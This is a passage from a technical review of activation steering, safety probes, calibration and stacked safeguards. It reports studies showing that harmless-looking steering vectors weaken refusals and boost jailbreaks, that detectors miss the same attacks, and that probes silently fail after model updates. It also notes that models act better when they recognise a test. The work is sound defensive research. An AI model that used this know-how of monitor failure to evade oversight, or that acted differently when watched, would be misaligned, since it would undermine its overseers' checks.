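The direction can also depend on the query. AutoSteer multiplies the activation by a trained matrix instead of using a fixed vector, so the direction varies with the activation. HyperSteer (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to generate the steering vectors. The best layers to steer vary too. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the best layers for each input and found that, for most combinations of trait and model, no fixed set of layers worked as well. Some strong fixed rules gave worse results than no steering. But the search requires the desired answer, so it can serve only as a benchmark for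 methods that an operator could use in practice.

### How reliably steering works

A steering vector that works well on one prompt can fail, have a weaker effect or even reverse the behaviour on another, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which summarises a systematic test by Tan and colleagues in 2024. The effect also varies with the model and the layer, and often doesn't carry over to unfamiliar prompts.

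A steering vector can improve the average score while making some answers worse. For example, if a vector raises a politeness score by 2 points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other 30%, the average still rises by 1.1 points. An operator should therefore look at how the effect varies across prompts as well as the mean.

One suspected cause is that the example pairs' activation differences point in many directions, so their average may represent none of them well. An operator can check this before deployment by comparing each pair's difference with the average.

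A simpler alternative to steering is to tell the model what to do in a prompt. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, found that even simple baselines beat steering with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable features. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) cite AxBench as a reason to question whether steering has real advantages over prompting. Written instructions are easier to test and inspect, so it makes sense to try them first.

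Steering may not work the way its inventors had in mind, which is by recreating the activation the model would have if it behaved that way without steering. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with a Qwen model changing verbs to the past tense and a Llama model translating English into Spanish. They gave each model prompts with correct examples and with the same examples scrambled, and measured how much the activation changed between the two. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as this natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. When the vectors were shrunk to the size of the natural change, they had almost no effect.

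Llama responded mainly to the vector built for the task, while Qwen also responded to several other directions of the same size. Shih and colleagues chose both settings because steering worked well in them, so the ratios may not be typical. But the ratios show that an effective vector can be far outside the range of ordinary activations.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) casts more doubt on the idea that one direction stands for one concept. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but, added together, steered the model towards an unrelated third. He built these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that ordinary ones do, but they mean an operator can't safely assume that doubling a vector doubles its effect or that adding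 two vectors combines their effects.

As with the probes for false answers, a direction that detects a behaviour well may be useless for controlling it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Across 16 models with up to eight billion parameters, a direction taken from a published probe for backdoor behaviour worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

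Pinto (2026) notes in *Present but Rescaled* that developers choose steering strengths almost entirely in single-exchange conversations. More and more models work as agents, however, and an operator who steers an agent should choose the strength again using complete tasks.

### Harmless aims and harmful answers

In 2026 several groups found that steering vectors meant for innocent purposes can make a model less safe. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, used harmless instructions to build two vectors that a developer might want, and applied them to three open chat models. One vector made the models more likely to produce JSON, a structured format that other software can read. The other made them more compliant, so that they would refuse fewer harmless requests.

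One vector raised the share of answers in valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. The other, a compliance vector, cut Gemma-7B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%.

Xiong and colleagues then gave the steered models 400 undisguised harmful requests. The JSON vector raised the share that Llama-2-7B answered from zero to 11.5%, and the compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's share from 2% to 38.5%. The compliance vector's harm far outweighed its benefit, because it had reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to zero.

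It's not very surprising that a vector meant to reduce refusals also weakens refusals of harmful requests. The JSON result is more worrying, because a developer would have little reason to repeat safety tests after changing the format.

Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded on 77% of requests against the original Llama-2-7B, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. For two other attacks, the JSON vector raised the success rate by only 4 and 6 percentage points, or two and three requests out of 50.

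Xiong and colleagues think the damage happens at the start of the answer. Chat models tend to commit to a refusal in their first few words, and both vectors changed the token probabilities most at that point. The researchers also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that steering moved about 60% of harmful prompts into the region occupied by harmless ones. The plot is weaker evidence because the plotting method can distort distances.

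### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation. They tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On undisguised harmful requests, steering typically changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. Under simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised that rate by more than 30 points, and the largest increase was 57. Other vectors lowered it by as much as 50 points.

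A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards openness usually made harmful answers more common, as one might guess, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less common. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Adding αv changes the activation's component along the refusal direction by

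α × (length of v) × (cosine similarity)

If a steering vector v has a length of 10 and a cosine similarity of −0.3 with the refusal direction, adding it once lowers the activation's component along that direction by 3, even though nobody designed v to affect refusals.

In five of the six models, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly the vectors affected one type of jailbreak. The smallest model showed no clear relationship. The published statistics imply that each fit used only about nine vectors.

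The overlap can also make a model refuse too much. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights pointed partly along the refusal direction, and it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. An operator who tests a steered model only on harmful requests could therefore mistake general unhelpfulness for better safety. The self-awareness vector pointed the other way, so it reduced false refusals and made harmful answers more common.

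### Repairing an unsafe vector

Li and colleagues tried to fix the problem by removing the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction before using it, but this usually undid only 15% to 25% of the change in harmful answers. They suggest this is because refusal probably depends on several directions, and because later layers can recreate the removed component.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead search for the direction r whose removal does the most to restore safety:

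v_repaired = v − (r · v)r

Subject to two limits, the search aims to make the steered model at least as likely as the unsteered one to use refusal words, such as "cannot", when a request is harmful. For a single refusal word, with probability p in the unsteered model and q in the steered one, the loss is p log(p/q). Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a loss of 0.99, while raising it to 0.95 gives a loss of −0.05, so the loss also somewhat favours making the model stricter than before.

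The limits prevent the search from solving the problem by making the model refuse everything. On prompts that call for the steered behaviour, the repaired vector must produce nearly the same token probabilities as the original vector. On harmless prompts, it must not make refusal words more likely than they are without steering. Each limit has a weight λ in the total loss, which the software updates after every step:

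λ ← max(0, λ + η(loss − limit))

The constant η sets the size of the update. The weight grows while the vector exceeds the limit and shrinks while the vector is within it.

Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. They measured harmful answers to undisguised requests and under six kinds of jailbreak, three of which the search had not used. The average rates at normal strength were:

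| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Repaired by constrained search | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering, and brought Llama close to its rate without steering. In the worst combination of behaviour and attack for Llama, the repair lowered the rate from 51.2% to 8.3%. The worst rate without steering was 4.7%, so the repair didn't undo all of the damage.

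The repaired vectors also kept most of their intended effect. On average, they changed the target behaviour 105% as much as the originals in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% as much in Llama and 88% as much in Qwen2.5-14B. False refusals did not measurably increase on ordinary requests. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than without steering.

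Both limits proved necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped them for one Llama vector, harmful answers fell slightly below the unsteered rate, but false refusals rose by 50 percentage points. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one reduced harmful answers a little further but lost more than half of the intended effect.

This is the most convincing repair so far, though the evidence comes from three fairly small models and three behaviours that Li and Kasneci chose because they respond well to steering. The search may also find a direction that isn't the best one, and a new jailbreak could exploit something the training prompts didn't cover. Xiong and colleagues suggest including harmful prompts when first building the vector, but they have only preliminary results.

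None of these measurements guarantees how a steered model will respond to the next prompt. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch, which means testing the model with and without it on harmful and harmless requests, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. A new version of the model also needs new tests.

### Steering in commercial products

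It is unclear whether any company currently steers a public model. The best-documented plan is Anthropic's short-lived hidden safeguard for Claude Fable 5. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the original system card that lists steering vectors as only one possible method. The passage therefore doesn't establish that steering vectors were ever used on customers' requests.

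Anthropic uses steering to test models before release. Its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes experiments that suppress the model's internal representations of being evaluated, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In another experiment, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from awareness that its work was being graded, which changed how it communicated during coding tasks. Outside developers can steer open-weight models with free software such as the IBM toolkit described in *AI Steerability 360* (2026). A customer who sees only a commercial model's finished text would have no easy way to tell whether the company had steered it.

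## How the methods interact when they are combined

A model computes its logits and text from its activations, so steering them also changes the inputs to every later probe, confidence score and output check. A threshold that worked before steering may then flag too much or too little. An operator who combines methods has to fit them in the right order and measure how often they fail on the same cases.

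### How steering moves a probe's scores

Suppose a linear probe reads the same layer at which an operator adds a steering vector v with strength α. The probe's score for an activation h becomes

w · (h + αv) + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · v)

Every score moves by the same amount, α(w · v), so the ranking of texts and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-positive rate changes. If harmless texts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold flags the top 1% of them, a shift of +1 raises the false-positive rate to about 9%. A shift of −1 lowers it to 0.04% but lets more harmful texts through. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores corrects either problem.

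If the operator uses projection to remove each activation's component along the probe's direction, w · h is zero for every text, so the probe gives every text the same score. Steering affects the layers after the steered one differently from text to text, so the operator has to retrain a probe that reads those layers on steered activations. A probe that reads a layer before the steered one gives any particular text the same score as before, though the steered model will write different text.

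Steering can change a model's confidence too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards doubt or confidence on questions that it could decline to answer. It declined 66.5% of questions at the doubtful extreme and 7.0% at the confident one. From the doubtful extreme to the confident one, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, and wrong answers rose from about 14 to about 43 per 100 questions asked. Steering also shifted the calibrated confidences, so a cut-off chosen before steering would no longer suit them.

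*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports widespread side effects of this kind across 67 behaviours in three open models. They are often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour may strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakens the first.

### The order of fitting

Each method should be fitted to the system as it will be when that method runs, which gives this order:

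1. Settle the system prompt and the steering vector, layer and strength. Any detector that switches the steering on belongs here too, because it reads the activations before they change.
2. Fit a Laplace approximation or a temperature to the steered model. An operator who uses both should fit the temperature second, because the Laplace approximation changes the probabilities that it has to correct.
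3. Train probes and response guards on the steered model's activations and answers, and choose their thresholds.
4. Set conformal thresholds last, on fresh examples that have passed through all the earlier steps.

Steps 2 and 3 can usually be done in either order, because a calibration temperature changes neither the activations nor the text. Seth and colleagues build a similar sequence into their software library. Developers repair or steer a model, measure its refusals and abilities again, and then deploy it behind guardrails.

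The conformal step needs fresh data because its proof assumes that the system treats calibration questions and new questions alike. This assumption fails if the operator has already used the calibration questions to fit an earlier part of the system, because that part was fitted using their answers but not the answer to the new question.

Calibration also has to come after the guards are in place, because they change which questions get through. Suppose a wrapper's sets miss the right answer to 100 of 1,000 questions, which meets its 10% target. If a guard blocks 200 questions, and only 4 of those were misses, the other 800 include 96 misses, or 12%. Calibrating only on questions that pass the guard restores the 10% target.

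### Temperature scaling and the size of prediction sets

Rescaling a model first doesn't affect a conformal wrapper's average coverage, as long as the operator sets the threshold afterwards on separate data. It can make the sets much larger, though. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested image classifiers with a coverage target of 90%. The results for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 were:

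| | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average set size, simple score (1 minus the probability) | 1.62 | 1.57 |
| Average set size, adaptive sets | 5.31 | 9.14 |
| Average coverage error in the worst 5% of categories, adaptive sets | 12.6 points | 9.0 points |

An adaptive set includes the most likely answers, added in order until their total probability reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold comes from a hard question with probabilities of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06, whose right answer is the second. The threshold is then 0.94, and an easy question with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gets a set of one. At a temperature of 2, the threshold falls to 0.85, but the easy question's top probability falls further, to 0.76, so its set has to include a second answer.

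Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same effect. On their CIFAR-100 network, adaptive sets grew from an average of 4.91 answers to 6.69 with temperature scaling and 7.55 with a Bayesian method based on the Laplace approximation. Both methods still cut calibration error by more than half. When they instead chose a temperature to make the sets smaller, it was below 1, which makes a model more confident. For one ImageNet classifier, a temperature of about 0.7 cut the average set from 9.1 answers to 4.8, while coverage stayed at 90%.

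Dabah and Tirer recommend using two separate temperatures, one for the confidence shown to people and one for building the prediction sets. Lowering the second temperature makes the sets smaller but coverage less even across categories, so the operator has to decide whether small sets or even coverage matters more.

### Better calibration without better choices

Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, tested whether recalibration helps a system decide which cases a simpler model can handle. On 35 numerical datasets, a small classifier called a gate classified each input by whether a single decision tree could replace a forest of 1,500 trees. A conformal threshold was set so that, with 90% confidence, the tree would be much worse than the forest on at most 20% of the cases routed to it. In this paper, "coverage"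 means the share of cases routed to the tree, not how often a prediction set contains the right answer.

At one tolerance for extra error, recalibration cut the gate's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.184 to 0.060, but the share of cases routed to the tree fell from 44.6% to 42.1%. A perfect gate could have routed 74%. The gate fell short because it ranked cases poorly, with a typical AUROC of only 0.58. If a correction keeps cases in the same order, a newly fitted threshold selects exactly the same ones. Uddin and colleagues attribute the small fall in routing to overconfident scores on borderline cases, but ties or reversed rankings on some datasets are a more likely cause.

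The same experiments show that a guarantee that holds on average can fail for the cases a rule selects. An alternative rule predicted how much worse the tree would do on each case, added a conformal safety margin, and sent the case to the tree if the total was low. The margin was valid on average across all cases, but the rule tended to select cases where the prediction was too optimistic. It exceeded the 20% limit in 56% of tests, and in 72% with a more flexible prediction model.

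### Correcting a frozen model within a harm budget

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models Under Missing Modalities*, combine rescaling, correction and conformal calibration in one system, GUARD. It is meant for frozen models that normally use several kinds of input but have lost some of them, such as a heart-trace classifier with missing leads. For each new case, GUARD

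1. rescales the model's probabilities with a temperature
2. finds similar past cases and averages their labels
3. blends the two: p_new = (1 − β) p_rescaled + β p_similar
4. estimates whether the blend is an improvement, and keeps the model's original output unless the estimate clears a threshold.

The weight β, between 0 and 1, comes from labelled data. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that, on average, at most 20% of all cases receive a correction that raises the loss by more than 0.05.

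GUARD uses three separate datasets: one supplies the past cases, another is used to fit the temperature, β and the estimate of improvement, and the third is used to set the threshold. If an example used to set the threshold were also among the past cases, GUARD could match it to itself and copy its label, which would make the corrections look safer than they are.

In one test, models judged a speaker's sentiment from sound or video without the words. Correcting every case raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points but harmed 33% of cases, while GUARD raised it by 5.1 points and harmed 10.6%. GUARD's average gains across seven benchmarks ranged from 1 to 19 points.

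The budget applies to all cases, including those GUARD leaves alone, so a larger share of the corrections can be harmful. Depending on the benchmark, 17% to 32% of applied corrections raised the loss beyond the tolerance. Most of these didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. GUARD did that in 1.3% to 6.4% of cases and fixed a wrong answer in 3.0% to 23.8%. The fitted system doesn't carry over to a different set of missing inputs. When Pham Cong and colleagues reused it on one, accuracy fell, and on one benchmark it harmed 52% of cases.

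### The arithmetic of stacked detectors

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and either can block a request. An attack gets through only if both miss it. That happens 1% of the time if their errors are independent and 10% of the time if they miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for miss rates m₁ and m₂:

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

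If two detectors each have a miss rate of 10%, the probability that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.4 gives a probability of 4.6%.

False alarms add up instead, because one is enough to block a harmless request. If the detectors have false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, the combined rate is

f₁ + f₂ − (share of harmless requests that both flag)

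Overlap therefore increases missed attacks but reduces false alarms. The effects reverse if the system blocks a request only when both detectors agree, as in a cascade whose second stage has to confirm the first. With miss rates of 10% and false-positive rates of 1%, the results are:

| | Independent errors | Errors on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Either can block: missed attacks | 1% | 10% |
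| Either can block: false alarms | 1.99% | 1% |
| Both must agree: missed attacks | 19% | 10% |
| Both must agree: false alarms | 0.01% | 1% |

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between detectors on 560 agent actions that a safety system should have blocked. The detectors were language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed text patterns.

| Pair | Missed by each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
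|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| A language model and the text patterns | 10.5% and 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(share that both miss) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two language models were worth about 1.3 layers. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one.

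The evidence that the patterns fail independently is weaker, because it rests on only seven joint misses. The true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Independence is also not enough on its own. The patterns missed 53% of dangerous actions in a separate collection that included cloud and database commands, which they weren't written for. Adding cloud rules cut the patterns' own miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three language-model judges had missed.

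### Why detectors fail together

Some attacks are harder to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, with 100 harmful requests. Adjusting for how often the unprotected model complied with each request removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards, excluding pairs with the strongest safeguard.

Two guards trained on the same synthetic examples are also likely to share a weakness on any topic missing from those examples. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of transliterated Telugu, an Indian language. If the classifier that reads prompts can't interpret it, the one that reads responses can't either. Miss rates measured in English are then a poor guide to the combined miss rate in transliterated Telugu.

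Attackers increase the overlap in what the layers miss because they look for prompts that beat every layer. Two detectors may together miss only 1% of the attacks in a test, but someone who finds one of those attacks can keep using it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a filter for unnatural text blocked every prompt that carried one machine-generated suffix and none of the attacks written in fluent sentences. Yang's test had no attackers who adapted to the detectors, so patterns and language models may not remain nearly independent when an attacker knows the patterns.

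### Measuring the overlap

To measure overlap, an operator can run every detector on the same labelled inputs and save each decision, even when an earlier layer would already have blocked the request. The operator can then compare the share of harmful inputs that two detectors both miss with the product of their individual miss rates, separately for each language, subject and type of attack. The most useful number for choosing a new layer is how many of the current system's misses it catches.

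The operator also has to decide whether sending a case to a person counts as catching it. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't.

A safeguard that never acts can produce a misleading correlation between failures. Two of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so their failures matched perfectly, as they would have with no safeguards at all. Including the unprotected model in the comparison reveals this problem.

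Testing layers separately can overestimate the safety of the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from tests of individual safeguards that attacks would succeed on 47% of requests against the six weaker safeguards together. When they attacked the assembled system, the rate was 57%.

The combined system also refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests suggested. When the seven safeguards ran one at a time, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. If their errors had been independent, the expected total would have been 81. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself, because some safeguards changed what the model read and wrote, and others reacted to those changes. The rates were high because the model was old and some of the safeguards were crude, but any operator who combines methods should test the finished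 system on both attacks and ordinary traffic.

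## What a model update does to probes, steering vectors and Laplace approximations

Test results for a system apply only to the model the operator tested. Developers release new versions, customers fine-tune models for their own work, and operators quantise them to save money. An activation probe, a steering vector or a Laplace approximation built for the old model will usually still run after these changes, but its results can be wrong without any error message.

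### Why these methods depend on one set of weights

The numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. They are useful to the model only because its later layers read them in a way that matches how its earlier layers wrote them. Suppose one layer computes h = Wx and the next computes Mh. Let R be a rotation and Rᵀ the opposite rotation, so that RᵀR = I. Replacing W with RW and M with MRᵀ gives

(MRᵀ)(RWx) = MWx

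The model's output stays the same, but the activation is now Rh, so a probe with weights w computes w · Rh instead of w · h. For example, a probe with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1 gives the activation (1.5, 0.5) an 82% probability of harm. If R is a 90-degree rotation, the same text produces the activation (−0.5, 1.5), and the probe's estimate falls to 3%.

Separately trained models seem to differ in just this way. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starting weights. Their activations differed by what looked statistically like a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder built for one version reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess. After McCann fitted one rotation to a single batch of activations, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the other version as on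 its own. These models have only 70 million parameters, so the result doesn't establish what happens in large ones.

An update usually changes a model less than training from scratch would, because it starts from the existing weights. How much it disturbs a probe depends on the kind of update.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with seven billion, then updated the models and ran the unchanged probes again. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that sound similar. Each of the 2,520 test cells is one combination of model, probe task, update, layer and random training sample. A large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

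| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only, by two other methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
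| LoRA adapter trained on a 4-bit model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The split between the two groups makes sense, because engineers design quantisation to preserve what a model computes and use fine-tuning to change it. Separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same probes, by almost the same amount. This supports treating an adapter as a change to the model, whether the operator keeps it separate or merges it.

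The cells in the table come from four fine-tuning runs on each of two models, and every merged adapter repeats a run already in the table, so the evidence is narrower than the number of cells makes it look. The contrast with quantisation is still far too large to be chance, and it holds in both models.

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cells. The rate was 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that these probes read. But fine-tuning on refusals did little harm to the probes for unsafe prompts, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it.

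Even a small fall in AUROC can matter at a strict threshold. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-positive rate they caught 11.7 percentage points fewer of the positive cases. The 11.7-point figure is noisy because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

Fine-tuning mostly moved the information that the probes needed and did not erase it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. That suggests a cheaper repair, called realignment, which needs no labels:

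1. Run the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and save both sets of activations.
2. Fit a matrix A that turns each new activation into a close match for the old one.
3. From then on, apply the old probe to Ah instead of h.

Duan tried this on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The standard for repair was loose, since a probe only had to regain half its lost AUROC or get above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would pass at 0.71. The results were usually much better. The privacy probes had lost between 0.13 and 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Mismatching the pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models. An operator has to save the old model, or at least its activations on a set of prompts, before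 switching to the new one.

Duan also predicted which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. When only 30% of the cells could be retested, choosing them by these predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. This could help a company with hundreds of probes, though an operator with two or three would do better to test them all.

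### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

All of these results concern AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold a deployed probe uses. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts on one public model, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the model's successor. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates to models with up to nine billion parameters.

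The largest rise came when the base version of Mistral 7B gave way to its chat version. The false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by just 0.0058. Seven of the tests show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of its old value | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
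| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tülu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The multiples are averages over many random splits of the data, so the first is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

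The probe in the last row poses the greatest safety risk. After the update, it raised almost no false alarms, which an operator might welcome, but it caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes needed repair.

Overall, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. Eight of those 11 tests were in a first group of nine, where most updates turned base models into chat models. The other three were in a second group of nine, where most updates were to models that had already learned to chat. The second group is a better guide for someone running an assistant, though the groups also differed in how the researchers fed prompts to the models. In all three of the second group's tests with large changes, the release had changed the model's configuration or prompt format along with its weights. In the four tests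 that changed only the weights, the rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. It therefore makes sense to treat a new prompt template as a model update too.

However, a change in the weights can be enough by itself to disturb a probe's threshold. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on different kinds of data, and safety examples disturbed the threshold much more than general instructions did. After only 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with one safety dataset and 1.6 times with the general one. Each result comes from a single training run, but they suggest that a short fine-tune meant to make a model safer can disrupt the probe that monitors it.

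The average can also look fine while the probe gets worse on one kind of prompt. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged ordinary harmless prompts 1.17 times as often as before, but flagged safe prompts that merely sound dangerous 2.18 times as often.

### How 1% becomes 15%

A model update, like steering, can shift all of a probe's scores by the same amount. This changes the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold but not the ranking of prompts. Suppose harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

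| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 15% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 37% | 83% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These invented numbers are close to the real ones for Mistral. If an operator received 100 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, the share of correct flags would fall from about 27% to about 5%.

A change in spread has a similar effect. If the update instead stretches every score by 25% away from the harmless mean, the ranking again stays the same, but the false-positive rate rises to 3.1%. Shire and Kim found that they needed both effects to account for what happened. With μ₀ and σ₀ as the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ as the values after it, they converted each old score s to

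s_new = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

In 63 combinations of update and layer, this formula gave the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for a shift alone. Among the 22 combinations where the rate really changed, the formula was that accurate in 77% of cases, compared with 41% for a shift alone.

The arithmetic explains how a probe can pass Duan's test and fail Shire and Kim's. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning often damaged the ranking in Duan's study but hardly at all in Shire and Kim's, and Shire and Kim say they can't account for the difference. Part of the reason may be that they averaged activations over the prompt and used each model's best layer, whereas Duan read only the last token and reported on six layers, good and bad. When Shire and Kim tested other layers, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. An operator should therefore check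 both the ranking and the threshold after fine-tuning.

### Resetting the threshold

Repairing the threshold is easy and requires no new labels or training. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model, scores them with the old probe, and picks a new threshold that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests in the first group.

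Those are averages over many samples, but an operator has only one sample. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true false-positive rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of samples. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

Counting how many of the same stored prompts now score above the old threshold can show whether it needs to be reset. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly raised no alarm in 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

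Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the probe's ability to catch harmful prompts. For Mistral, the probe caught 40% of them before the update and 35% after the reset, at the same false-positive rate. The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless traffic the probe will see. Using recent unlabelled traffic instead is risky because its share of harmful prompts varies. When that share rose from 1% to 5% between the two samples Shire and Kim compared, the new threshold was far too high, and on one dataset the probe caught less than a quarter of harmful prompts. Anyone who can tamper with the stored prompts can distort the threshold and weaken the probe, so the operator must control who can change them.

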